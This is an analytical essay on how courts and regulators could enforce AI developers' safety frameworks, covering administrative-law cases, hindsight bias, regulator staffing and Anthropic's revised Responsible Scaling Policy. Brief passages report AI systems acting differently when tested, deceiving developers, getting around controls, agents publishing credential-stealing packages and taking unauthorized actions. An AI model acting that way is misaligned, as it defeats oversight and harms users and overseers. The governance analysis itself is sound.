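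The case partly supports both men. The first three judges did what Bazelon feared and probably got the answer wrong, since the lead in Americans' blood fell sharply as refiners took it out of petrol. But the majority studied the same material and handled it fairly well. For example, they agreed with the EPA that a study of London taxi drivers proved little, because nobody had measured the lead in the air the drivers breathed.

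Bazelon's approach is attractive for safety frameworks because a judge who knows nothing about machine learning could still find out whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group saw the test results, listened to people who disagreed and wrote down its reasons. However, a committee can do all of this and still approve an inadequate safeguard, and a company that expects judges to check only its procedure will make sure the paperwork looks good.

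### What the Supreme Court left to judges

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected Bazelon's approach two years later, in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. NRDC* (1978). Bazelon had overturned a rule on the environmental effects of nuclear fuel because the hearing behind it gave environmental groups too little chance to test the government's evidence about waste. The Court reversed his decision, holding that Congress had set minimum procedures for federal agencies and that judges could not normally add others, such as cross-examination. Judges could still ask whether an agency's evidence supported its conclusion, which is closer to Leventhal's view.

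A later version of the same rule reached the Court in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its officials to assume, when licensing a reactor, that a permanent underground store for the waste would leak nothing, although no such store existed. The Court again ruled unanimously, upholding the assumption. It said that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Deference means accepting another body's judgement on a question instead of deciding it afresh. Judges still had to check that the Commission had considered the uncertainty and explained its decision.

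*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended federal courts' forty-year practice of accepting an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. Courts must now work out the best reading themselves, although Congress can still expressly leave a definition to the agency. The decision did not end deference to an agency's findings of fact.

These cases give federal judges final authority over what a statute means, but much less authority over scientific findings. Suppose Congress let a federal regulator block "unsafe" models. A judge would decide what "unsafe" meant, but would probably accept the regulator's finding that a particular model could write working cyberweapons. Some questions are both legal and scientific. For example, whether a safeguard is "adequate" depends on what the word means and on how well the safeguard works.

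A bigger difficulty in applying these cases to AI is that they all depend on a federal agency having already studied the question. When a state attorney general sues a developer for breaking a safety promise, usually no agency has. The judge has no particular reason to defer to the attorney general on the facts, because the attorney general is one of the parties. The developer has studied the question in depth, but a court that deferred to it would provide little outside enforcement. The judge or jury must therefore decide from scratch, with help from experts hired by the two sides. Leventhal himself said that reviewing an agency's decision was less demanding than this.

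### How much science do judges understand?

American judges also have to decide which experts a jury may hear. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to consider, among other things, whether a test could prove the expert's theory false, how often the method gives wrong answers, and whether scientists generally accept it. Many states have adopted similar rules.

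Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, surveyed a representative sample of 400 state judges about these criteria. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role in screening experts. But only 5 percent showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea that a scientific theory must be open to disproof, and only 4 percent showed one of error rates. The judges gave most weight to general acceptance.

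The survey is 25 years old and probably makes judges look worse than they are in court, where lawyers on each side have weeks to explain the concepts. Judges also seem to have taken the job seriously. In *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox*, Jurs recounts earlier research concluding that standards of reliability had tightened after *Daubert*, encouraging litigants to challenge each other's experts more often. Still, *The Hidden Daubert Factor* (2014) notes that earlier studies had found judges using error rates less than the other criteria.

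This gap is worrying in AI cases because many of the disputes will be about error rates. A judge who doesn't see why 300 successful tests are compatible with 10,000 failures will tend to believe the developer. General acceptance isn't much of a substitute, since the methods are too new for scientists to have settled on any. It may also favour the defendants, because many of the people who test frontier models work for the companies that build them, so the methods the field accepts may just be the ones those companies use.

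### Judging a promise after an accident

Many lawsuits begin after something has gone wrong, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. In a negligence case, judges and jurors are supposed to set the outcome aside and ask what the defendant should have known beforehand. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can do this.

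Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates listened to a half-hour recording, with slides, about a drawbridge in Duluth. An operator who watched the bridge through the winter would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage, so hiring one was worthwhile if the chance of a flood in any year was more than 10 percent. Some students heard the evidence presented as a planning hearing and had to decide whether the city should hire the operator. The rest heard the same evidence presented as a trial, after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery.

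Only 24 percent of the students at the planning hearing wanted to hire the operator, while 57 percent of those at the trial thought the city should have done so. In half of the trials, the judge warned about hindsight and told the students to think of how else events could have turned out. The warning made almost no difference, as 56 percent of the students who heard it held the city liable, compared with 58 percent of those who didn't.

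The participants were students who decided alone, without the discussion jurors have and without instructions about the burden of proof. Kamin and Rachlinski also accept that the students at the planning hearing may have been the ones who made the mistake, because people may underestimate a danger that has never happened. This seems a real possibility for AI, where the worst accidents developers plan for have not happened.

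The evidence on professional judges is mixed. *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001) reports an experiment in which 167 federal magistrate judges read a hypothetical case, were told how the appeal had ended, and were asked which of three results had been the most likely. They tended to choose the result they had been told. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 experiment by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan with 84 German judges, most of them early in their careers. Judges who knew that harm had occurred thought it more foreseeable than the others did and were more likely to find the defendant negligent.

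But Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011), in *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight*, found something different when they asked 900 American judges whether the police had sufficient grounds for a search. Judges who knew what the search had turned up were worse at estimating how likely that result had been, yet they made much the same rulings as judges who didn't know. This may be because judges can compare the facts with thousands of precedents on police searches instead of relying on intuition about probability. Courts have hardly any precedents on AI safety, so I expect AI cases to look more like the German experiment. All of these experiments used invented cases, and *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals’ Decision-Making*, a 2022 review, warns that judges may behave differently in real ones.

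Hindsight could strongly affect how a court interprets a safety promise. A framework may commit a developer to safeguards that are "sufficient" for the risk, and before an accident reasonable people could disagree about what that requires. Afterwards, the safeguards will look obviously insufficient. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California calls the break-in at Hugging Face foreseeable, and a jury would have to judge that claim knowing the break-in had happened. At a large company, someone has probably written a memo warning of almost any accident. There will also be memos about accidents that never happened, but the plaintiff has no reason to show those to the jury.

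Hindsight therefore increases false alarms after accidents, because a developer that took a sensible risk and had bad luck may lose in court. It doesn't help catch breaches that haven't yet hurt anyone, and a developer whose reckless risk causes no harm may never be sued.

Ignoring outcomes completely would be wrong, though. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticises courts for failing to consider systematically what an outcome can reveal about the original risk or the quality of the decision. Suppose a safeguard seems equally likely to have a 1 percent or a 10 percent chance of failing each year. If it fails in its first year, the probability that it had the 10 percent failure rate rises from 50 to 91 percent. The failure is good evidence that the safeguard was weak but much weaker evidence that the developer should have known this, and jurors may struggle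 to separate the two questions.

If a plaintiff asks for an injunction before a model's release, the court can't be swayed by hindsight bias, because nobody knows the outcome yet. But the court is then in the same position as the Duluth planners, and may be too relaxed about the risk.

### Who works for the regulators?

A regulator can employ people who understand the technology, which is probably its main advantage over a court. The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest legal powers over frontier models so far, but it is small. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety* reports that the Commission counted more than 140 staff before those powers took effect in August 2026, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the unit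 that evaluates the most advanced models at 36 people in July. The figures may differ only because they were counted at different times and in different ways.

According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, this unit and the one that handles compliance together had 71 people in August, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts in 2027, for a total of about 111. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The Commission can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts, and it has appointed an Oxford professor, Alessandro Abate, as chief scientific adviser.

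AI companies' higher pay makes it harder for regulators to recruit technical staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found in 2025 that the Office was advertising salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn over $1 million. The Office can also hire only EU citizens, and its recruitment takes so many months that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.

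The UK's AI Security Institute has done better. In August 2025 it had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. It can pay more than normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. It started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's budget. But Britain had given it no AI law to enforce, so it advised and tested instead. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation likewise began as a body that tests models with the companies' agreement.

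An enforcer doesn't need as many staff as the companies it supervises, and ninety good engineers can achieve a lot if they choose their questions well. But they do need access to the companies' models. The Next Web reported that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Since August the Commission has been able to demand access. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) still reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

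### Skill and information

A regulator that can't judge a model may lack skilled staff or the information they would need. It's important to know which, because hiring won't supply missing information, and internal documents won't help staff who can't understand them.

California's main problem is a lack of information. Under SB 53, developers report the most serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, and LawAI's recommendations on the California law describe how little a regulator may be told. A loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. A report need only include the date of the incident, the reason it meets the legal definition, whether the company was using the model internally, and a brief description. SB 53 doesn't let the office demand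 a follow-up report or a technical investigation. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, so a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing those risks less thoroughly.

The EU has a similar gap. Its AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents", but legislators wrote the definition for finished AI products, and the property damage it covers seems to be only physical. The Commission's non-binding guidelines say that serious cybersecurity breaches also count. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but not a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded a public library of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

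Courts tend to have the opposite problem. Once a lawsuit survives its early stages, the plaintiff can usually demand internal documents and question employees under oath. A judge in San Francisco could therefore have far more information about a model than the emergency office has, but be much less able to interpret it.

Skill and information also won't be enough to answer some questions. Rost contrasts frontier models with COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to predict whether offenders will commit further crimes. COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model. Its maker treats the method as a trade secret, but if a court forced the company to disclose it, anyone with statistical training could assess it. But some recent AI models detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. Rost argues that even full access to a model's weights and training records doesn't solve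 this problem.

If nobody can tell whether a model is safe, the argument for leaving the decision to the developer is weaker. Its experts are better informed than a judge, but they may still be guessing, and they have a financial interest in the answer. Someone still has to decide who should bear the risk of being wrong. The majority in *Ethyl* thought that regulating under this kind of uncertainty was mostly a matter of policy. Neither an engineer nor a single judge has a special claim to make such decisions, but a legislature could settle in advance whether the developer must prove that a safeguard works or the enforcer must prove that it doesn't.

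### Did the company do what it said?

Courts already decide cases about patents, drug side effects and collapsed buildings. The two sides' experts criticise each other's evidence, and a federal judge can also appoint a neutral expert. In 1996, Judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists to examine claims that silicone breast implants caused diseases of the immune system. They reported in 1998 that the evidence didn't support the claims. The example is encouraging, but the panel took two years and had a large body of published research to draw on. An AI developer may replace a model several times in two years. Neutral experts would also be hard to find, because many of the best-qualified people have worked for a developer or might like to.

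An enforcer often has to decide only whether a company did what it said it would do, not whether its model is safe. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety document it had promised, anyone could have found this out by looking for the document. If a developer promises to give two outside organisations access to each model for four weeks before release, a court can settle the matter by checking a few emails and dates. Judges are good at deciding questions like these, which cover some valuable promises.

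The more loosely a safety promise is worded, the more technical judgment it takes to decide whether the developer kept it. Suppose a developer promises only to "test for dangerous cyber capabilities before release", and then spends one afternoon running an automated test. The judge must decide whether that was enough to count, which probably means hearing experts on what other companies do. If the promise is to release a model only when safeguards "sufficiently minimise" the risk, the judge must answer the full technical question of whether the safeguards were sufficient.

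A court could avoid some of this by asking whether the developer honestly made the judgement it promised to make. The court would check whether the responsible committee met, whether it believed the safeguards were sufficient, and whether it had any evidence for that belief. This is roughly Bazelon's approach, and *Vermont Yankee* does not prevent it, because the court would be enforcing a procedure that the company chose for itself. This test would catch a company that released a model after its own experts had concluded that the safeguards were inadequate, but it would miss one whose committee was sincere but incompetent.

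Developers write their own safety promises, so if courts strictly enforce precise promises but not vague ones, a company's lawyers will recommend more vague promises like OpenAI's "may solicit and obtain input", which is nearly impossible to break.

Legislators can reduce the expertise judges need by tying duties to events that anyone can observe. One of SB 53's reporting duties applies when a model's deception of its developer "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". LawAI doubts that a developer can make this judgement with confidence, and a court would find it at least as hard. LawAI proposes that developers instead report whenever a model gets around its developer's controls, whether or not any harm results. Parties could still argue about what counts as a control, but a judge could resolve most of these disputes by finding out what the model did.

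However, a precise promise, such as one to run a particular test, remains easy to enforce even after models have learned to recognise the test, when its results may no longer show how they behave outside it.

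## When would enforcing a promise block a safer course?

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety promise, which was to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped the promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and argued that this would make people safer. No outsider could stop the change. An outsider with that power would have had to decide whether Anthropic was correcting a mistake or escaping the promise just before it became hard to keep.

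### What Anthropic had promised

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, matched capability thresholds with safeguards, as other developers' frameworks later did. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-3 in some detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, because they were for models several generations away.

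Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

The promise always let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in some circumstances. At first this required an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, a competitor's inadequate safeguards could be enough to justify it. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

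Anthropic could also revise the policy, and did so several times before 2026. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it decided that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as technically skilled employees, from stealing a model. It reasoned that people trying to build a biological weapon were more likely to get help through a jailbreak, a way of tricking a model past its safeguards, than through theft. That may be true, but an enforcer should closely examine any decision to weaken a requirement in the same month the company has to meet it.

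Strict enforcement would have caused at least one false alarm in the policy's first year. Anthropic admits in its log of revisions that it finished one round of tests three days late, and says the extra time made the tests better. It also admits that some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. That breach would have been worth pursuing, since a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe.

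### What version 3.0 changed

The table compares the two versions. It relies mainly on Williams and Freund's analysis in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause, unless the exit applies | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required |
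| Security against theft by states | Expected at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| A model that could do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must make a case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Threshold removed |
| A model that dramatically speeds up AI research | Much stronger safeguards | Work towards published goals |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, including on some internal models |
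| Future safety work | Broad standards for later levels | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of specific but non-binding goals |

Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the risks it covers, along with a reference to cyber operations, and didn't explain why.

Anthropic retained two narrower promises to delay, both of which apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that can dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all its competitors with such models can already make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

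Anthropic has released four more versions since, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), dated July 8, was still current on December 2. Some later changes strengthened the policy. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Other changes are harder to classify. Under Version 3.4, the threshold for AI research isn't met if AI tools are speeding up the work but overall progress isn't accelerating. Version 3.4 also guarantees a completely unredacted Risk Report to fewer employees: at least 200, down from all staff with regular clearance.

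### Karnofsky's case against rigid promises

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. In 2023 he worked with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to develop the idea of policies like this one, and he joined Anthropic full time in 2025. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives his own views, not the company's. But he is an employee defending his own project, and much of his evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where outsiders can't check it.

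Karnofsky points out that a promise about future safeguards depends on the company's prediction of what it will need to do. A rigid promise makes it harder to do the wrong thing later if the company predicts correctly, but it gets in the way of doing the right thing if the company predicts badly. Because AI changes quickly, he thinks it is difficult to write a promise that will still be good in a few years.

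A bad promise uses up the time of the people who care most about safety, since they do much of the work of complying with it. Staff who find a requirement unreasonable may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. If admitting a model is dangerous would force the company to stop work, the promise can also bias the company's view of the facts.

Not all of Karnofsky's examples support his conclusion. He thinks the old policy worked fairly well against jailbreaks. Anthropic needed many teams to cooperate on classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers), and a public promise made it clear to all of them that this work was a priority. He doubts that the company would have achieved the same protection without the promise, although he isn't sure the protection was worth the effort.

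In security, the promise led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting its models' weights from theft. It worked especially hard to limit how fast data could leave its systems, which makes a very large file harder to copy. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it took attention away from many duller improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of threats. Staff also disagreed about what the standard meant, and some thought it required Anthropic to stop its own most skilled engineers from stealing a model. Karnofsky considers that unrealistic in the time available.

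Preparation for ASL-4 and ASL-5 went worst. People generally understood these levels to require protection against state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then without slowing down drastically, perhaps for years. The teams could either gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope the thresholds were further away. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities, though he doesn't think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements.

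None of this would justify dropping the pause if pausing were clearly the safest response to a dangerous model. Karnofsky thinks it often wouldn't be, because some competitors would treat Anthropic's pause as an opportunity. He also doubts that a pause would alarm governments into acting, since a company may spend a long time unable to show either that its model is safe or that it's dangerous. For example, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

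He concludes that a company should set public goals that are ambitious but achievable, and rely on embarrassment to make it meet them. There is a little evidence that this can work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company finished building an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months ahead of its target. But Anthropic set the goal itself, judged its own success, and had been moderately confident from the start that it would succeed. It's less clear what embarrassment would achieve if meeting a goal meant delaying a profitable model.

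### The critics

Most of the critics object less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had described the old one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the company broke promises people had relied on, making it harder for anyone to trust it or for developers and governments to cooperate. He still prefers openly withdrawing a promise to quietly breaking it later.

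Oliver Habryka, a critic who commented on Karnofsky's post, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". When someone complained online that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the person evidently hadn't read it. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them.

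The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh added that the stronger impression had helped Anthropic to recruit people worried about safety, dismiss its critics and argue for voluntary promises when governments were more open to strict regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted that the policy had played some role in recruitment but disputed the point about regulation. He thought he and others had shown poor judgement in making the promises sound so firm, though he considered version 3.0 an improvement.

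Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the misleading impression, but he wants people to judge a revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a promise is bad. He leaves out the effect on developers' other promises. If developers can withdraw a promise whenever they think of a better policy, all their promises become less credible, including the good ones. An enforcer would need to weigh that loss of credibility even if it agreed with everything else Karnofsky says.

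Habryka partly agrees. He calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wants the company held accountable for making the promise. He had warned for years that Anthropic couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers, and says employees told him he didn't understand security. On this view, the failure happened in 2023, when Anthropic made a promise it couldn't keep, and a veto in 2026 would have come too late to prevent it.

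Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the revision but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and later use the exit, or drop it openly. They didn't expect the company to pause, and the exit would have given it a reason to play down how much risk it was adding. They therefore prefer dropping the promise openly, although they think this makes the deployment of dangerously risky models more likely. They also point out that Anthropic could have offered more in exchange, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

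The old exit applied only when a competitor was already at or near a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic is now willing to reach that threshold first, which is a much larger change than admitting that the exit existed. Chris Painter of METR worried that without clear thresholds, danger could increase gradually with no single moment that set off an alarm.

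### If an outsider could have vetoed the revision

An enforcer that could only enforce the existing text couldn't have stopped version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic had ASL-3 safeguards in place and had found that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, was below the next research threshold. If that finding was right, the company wasn't in breach, and it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. The enforcer could have checked the finding and whether the board had approved the new version. SB 53 works in much the same way, since it lets developers revise their frameworks without permission.

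An enforcer with a veto would have to compare the new policy with the old one and block changes that were too likely to do harm, given the stakes on each side. It could err by judging version 3.0 as a single package, because the case for some parts was much stronger than for others.

A competent enforcer would have approved the new reports and goals. Karnofsky says they were hard to combine with the old promises, since teams need to know whether to work on achievable goals or on whatever would make the risk very low. That concern is reasonable for the Roadmap but less convincing for the Risk Reports, because Anthropic had already published similar documents under the old policy, including one on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6 two weeks before the revision. The enforcer could have asked for the reports without giving up the promise to pause.

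Anthropic had planned to write lists of safeguards for future safety levels, but replaced them with a recommendation that developers make a strong argument for safety. The enforcer would probably have allowed this too, since there were no lists to enforce. It might have asked to see any drafts of the ASL-4 list, to check that Anthropic wasn't abandoning a workable standard just before publishing it.

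Whether to enforce the promise of security against states would have been a closer decision. In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) quoted a report by the research institute RAND, which found that RAND's highest security standard, SL5, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. But Williams and Freund report that the standard Anthropic moved into its recommendations was SL4, one level down, and evidence that a company can't reach SL5 doesn't show that it can't reach SL4. The enforcer would have needed an independent estimate of what SL4 would cost, how long it would take and which other security work it would displace. It could have allowed the change and asked for dated intermediate steps if SL4 would take three years, but it should have refused if SL4 would take nine months and a tolerable amount of money.

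The enforcer would have had good reason to stop Anthropic from removing the first research threshold from its policy. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a case that it had identified and reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed this threshold, and two weeks later it removed the threshold.

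Anthropic may have had an innocent reason for dropping the duty, since it had already started to write sabotage reports for its strongest models whether or not they crossed the line. But in that case keeping the duty would have meant little extra work, so a wrongful veto would have done little damage. A wrongful approval would have removed a safeguard just as it was about to apply. The enforcer could have changed its mind if Anthropic had shown that the new Risk Reports would always contain an equally demanding argument.

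Anthropic gave no reason for no longer listing nuclear and radiological weapons as risks, or for dropping the reference to cyber operations. Williams and Freund suggest it may have decided that these were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. An enforcer could have sent this part back and asked for the reasoning. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the company was delaying a model to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Few people could have predicted that in February, but it suggests that asking for the reasoning would have been worthwhile.

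### The pause

The promise to pause is much harder to judge, because the two sides measure safety differently. Anthropic asks how its choices change the total risk from all developers. If it stops and a less careful company takes the lead, the world may be more dangerous even though Anthropic's own models have become less so. Many critics ask whether Anthropic itself is imposing an unacceptable risk on everyone else, and don't think a competitor's recklessness excuses it. More evidence about the effects of a pause would help an enforcer apply Anthropic's measure, but not choose between the two. A legislature should make that choice, just as it should set the burden of proof.

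Even on Anthropic's measure, the answer depends on what the company would have done if the promise had stayed in force. Suppose there is a probability k that it would really have paused at the threshold, and that this would have reduced the total risk by R. Otherwise it would have used the exit or persuaded itself that its model was below the line, and the distorted assessments would have increased the risk by D. Keeping the promise is then worthwhile if:

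k × R > (1 − k) × D

If there were a 10 percent chance of a real pause, R would have to be more than nine times D. At 50 percent, R would only have to be larger than D.

Karnofsky assumes that k is very low because he doesn't believe such a policy would make any leading company slow down significantly on its own. That was reasonable for a voluntary promise, but an enforcer able to veto the revision might also be able to make Anthropic keep the promise, which would raise k. Enforcement would probably also raise D, because staff would be under even more pressure not to admit that a model has crossed the line if admitting it would certainly stop the company's work. The veto would therefore have been most useful to an enforcer that could test the models itself.

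The enforcer would also have needed Anthropic's internal drafts and messages about risk assessments, to see whether anyone had softened a conclusion to avoid a pause. Evidence of softening would have supported Karnofsky's claim that the promise was doing harm, but it would also have shown that the company needed closer supervision. Forecasts of when Anthropic's models would cross the thresholds, and of how far its competitors trailed, would have helped the enforcer judge whether a pause would hand the lead to someone worse.

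A competent enforcer might reasonably have refused to delete the promise in February. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, had "not yet arisen", and the old exit already covered much of that situation. The enforcer could have offered to clarify the exit while keeping the pause for cases in which Anthropic would be the first to create a new danger. Karnofsky would reply that the promise was already distorting the company's work every day, and that if Anthropic used the exit later, other developers would learn that such promises mean nothing. The enforcer would have had to take the claim about distortion seriously if the internal documents supported it.

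Later events give both sides some support. Anthropic reached the second research threshold less than nine months after the revision. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on November 10 the company told investors it had "met this threshold", based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had said its newest model, Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met the threshold.

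Under the old policy, this announcement could have led to a pause. But the old threshold concerned what a model could do, so Anthropic might have argued that no existing model had crossed it. It might also have avoided making the announcement. Karnofsky predicted that the company would find it easier to be honest about risk once honesty no longer triggered a drastic penalty, and this looks like an example. A critic could equally say that Anthropic acknowledged the danger only after dropping the promise that might have required a pause. The remaining, narrower promises offer little help, because the first requires clear evidence that no competitor is close, and the second requires strong evidence that all competitors are safe.

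Anthropic has since slowed down anyway. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) reports that the company announced on November 30 that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes an earlier pause, during which the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work until their teams met set criteria. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a full pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants legislation to slow down the leading companies.

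These delays show that a developer can slow down without a binding promise. They also weaken the argument that it can't afford to. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. But six weeks is far shorter than the years Karnofsky feared, and Anthropic chose both the delay's length and the conditions for ending it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit working on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) after the earlier pauses that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

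Outside experts can help verify whether a model has crossed a threshold, but may not give an enforcer a definite answer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive access to Anthropic's private data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, almost four months before Anthropic announced meeting it. An enforcer holding Anthropic to the old promise would have had to decide whether "plausible" was enough to order a pause.

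## Why did nuclear safety rules keep tightening, and what did it cost?

Opponents of strict AI regulation often cite American nuclear power as a warning. Through the 1970s and early 1980s regulators kept adding safety requirements, the cost of a reactor rose several times over, and after 1978 utilities ordered no new ones for about thirty years. Critics call this ratcheting, meaning that regulators keep tightening requirements and rarely loosen them, regardless of whether the benefits justify the cost.

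The warning usually leaves out how the tightening began. For its first twenty years the industry had a regulator with the opposite fault.

### The regulator that promoted reactors

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, mainly to develop weapons. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and expected the AEC both to help the new industry grow and to protect the public from it.

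These two jobs soon conflicted. In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, near Detroit. The AEC's own safety advisers wrote that nobody had enough information to be sure it could run there without danger to the public. The AEC approved construction anyway and refused to publish the advisers' letter. Congress responded in 1957 with a law that made the advisers' group, now called the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, permanent and its reports on licence applications public. Some of Fermi 1's fuel melted in 1966, though very little radiation escaped.

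The AEC withheld other bad news. In the mid-1960s scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that the worst possible accident at a large reactor might kill 45,000 people, but the AEC didn't release their work until 1973. At hearings in 1972 on whether emergency cooling systems would work, engineers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted the commission's assumptions.

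The AEC's safety staff tightened many rules in these years, so it would be unfair to say the whole agency served the industry. But its leaders had a reason to hide problems, and once outsiders discovered this, they had little reason to trust the agency's reassurances, even well-founded ones.

Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety in January 1975, and a separate agency took over promotion. This removed the conflict of interest, but it also left the NRC with no official reason to care whether reactors were built.

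### How the rules tightened

A utility needed two licences. Regulators granted a construction permit on the basis of a preliminary design, and decided years later whether the finished plant could operate. Engineers completed much of the design during construction, and regulators could keep asking for changes. Making a company alter an existing plant or an approved design to meet a new requirement is called backfitting.

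There were good reasons for many of these requirements. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to some insulation while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables. Cables for safety systems meant to back each other up ran close together, so one fire disabled several of those systems. The NRC later required plants to separate or protect such cables, which is much more expensive in a half-finished building than at the design stage. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accidents like this justified at least some of the new rules, but in the worst cases builders had to redo a great deal of work partway through construction.

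Delay was expensive even when no work had to be redone. If a utility had borrowed $2 billion at 12 percent interest, each extra year would add $240 million in interest.

Radiation rules could also tighten without anyone rewriting them. The NRC sets maximum doses, but it also requires companies to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Companies must therefore keep trying to reduce doses even when they are already below the maximum (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*). The principle rests on a model which assumes that any dose of radiation, however small, adds a proportionate risk of cancer, so that reducing the dose further always has some benefit.

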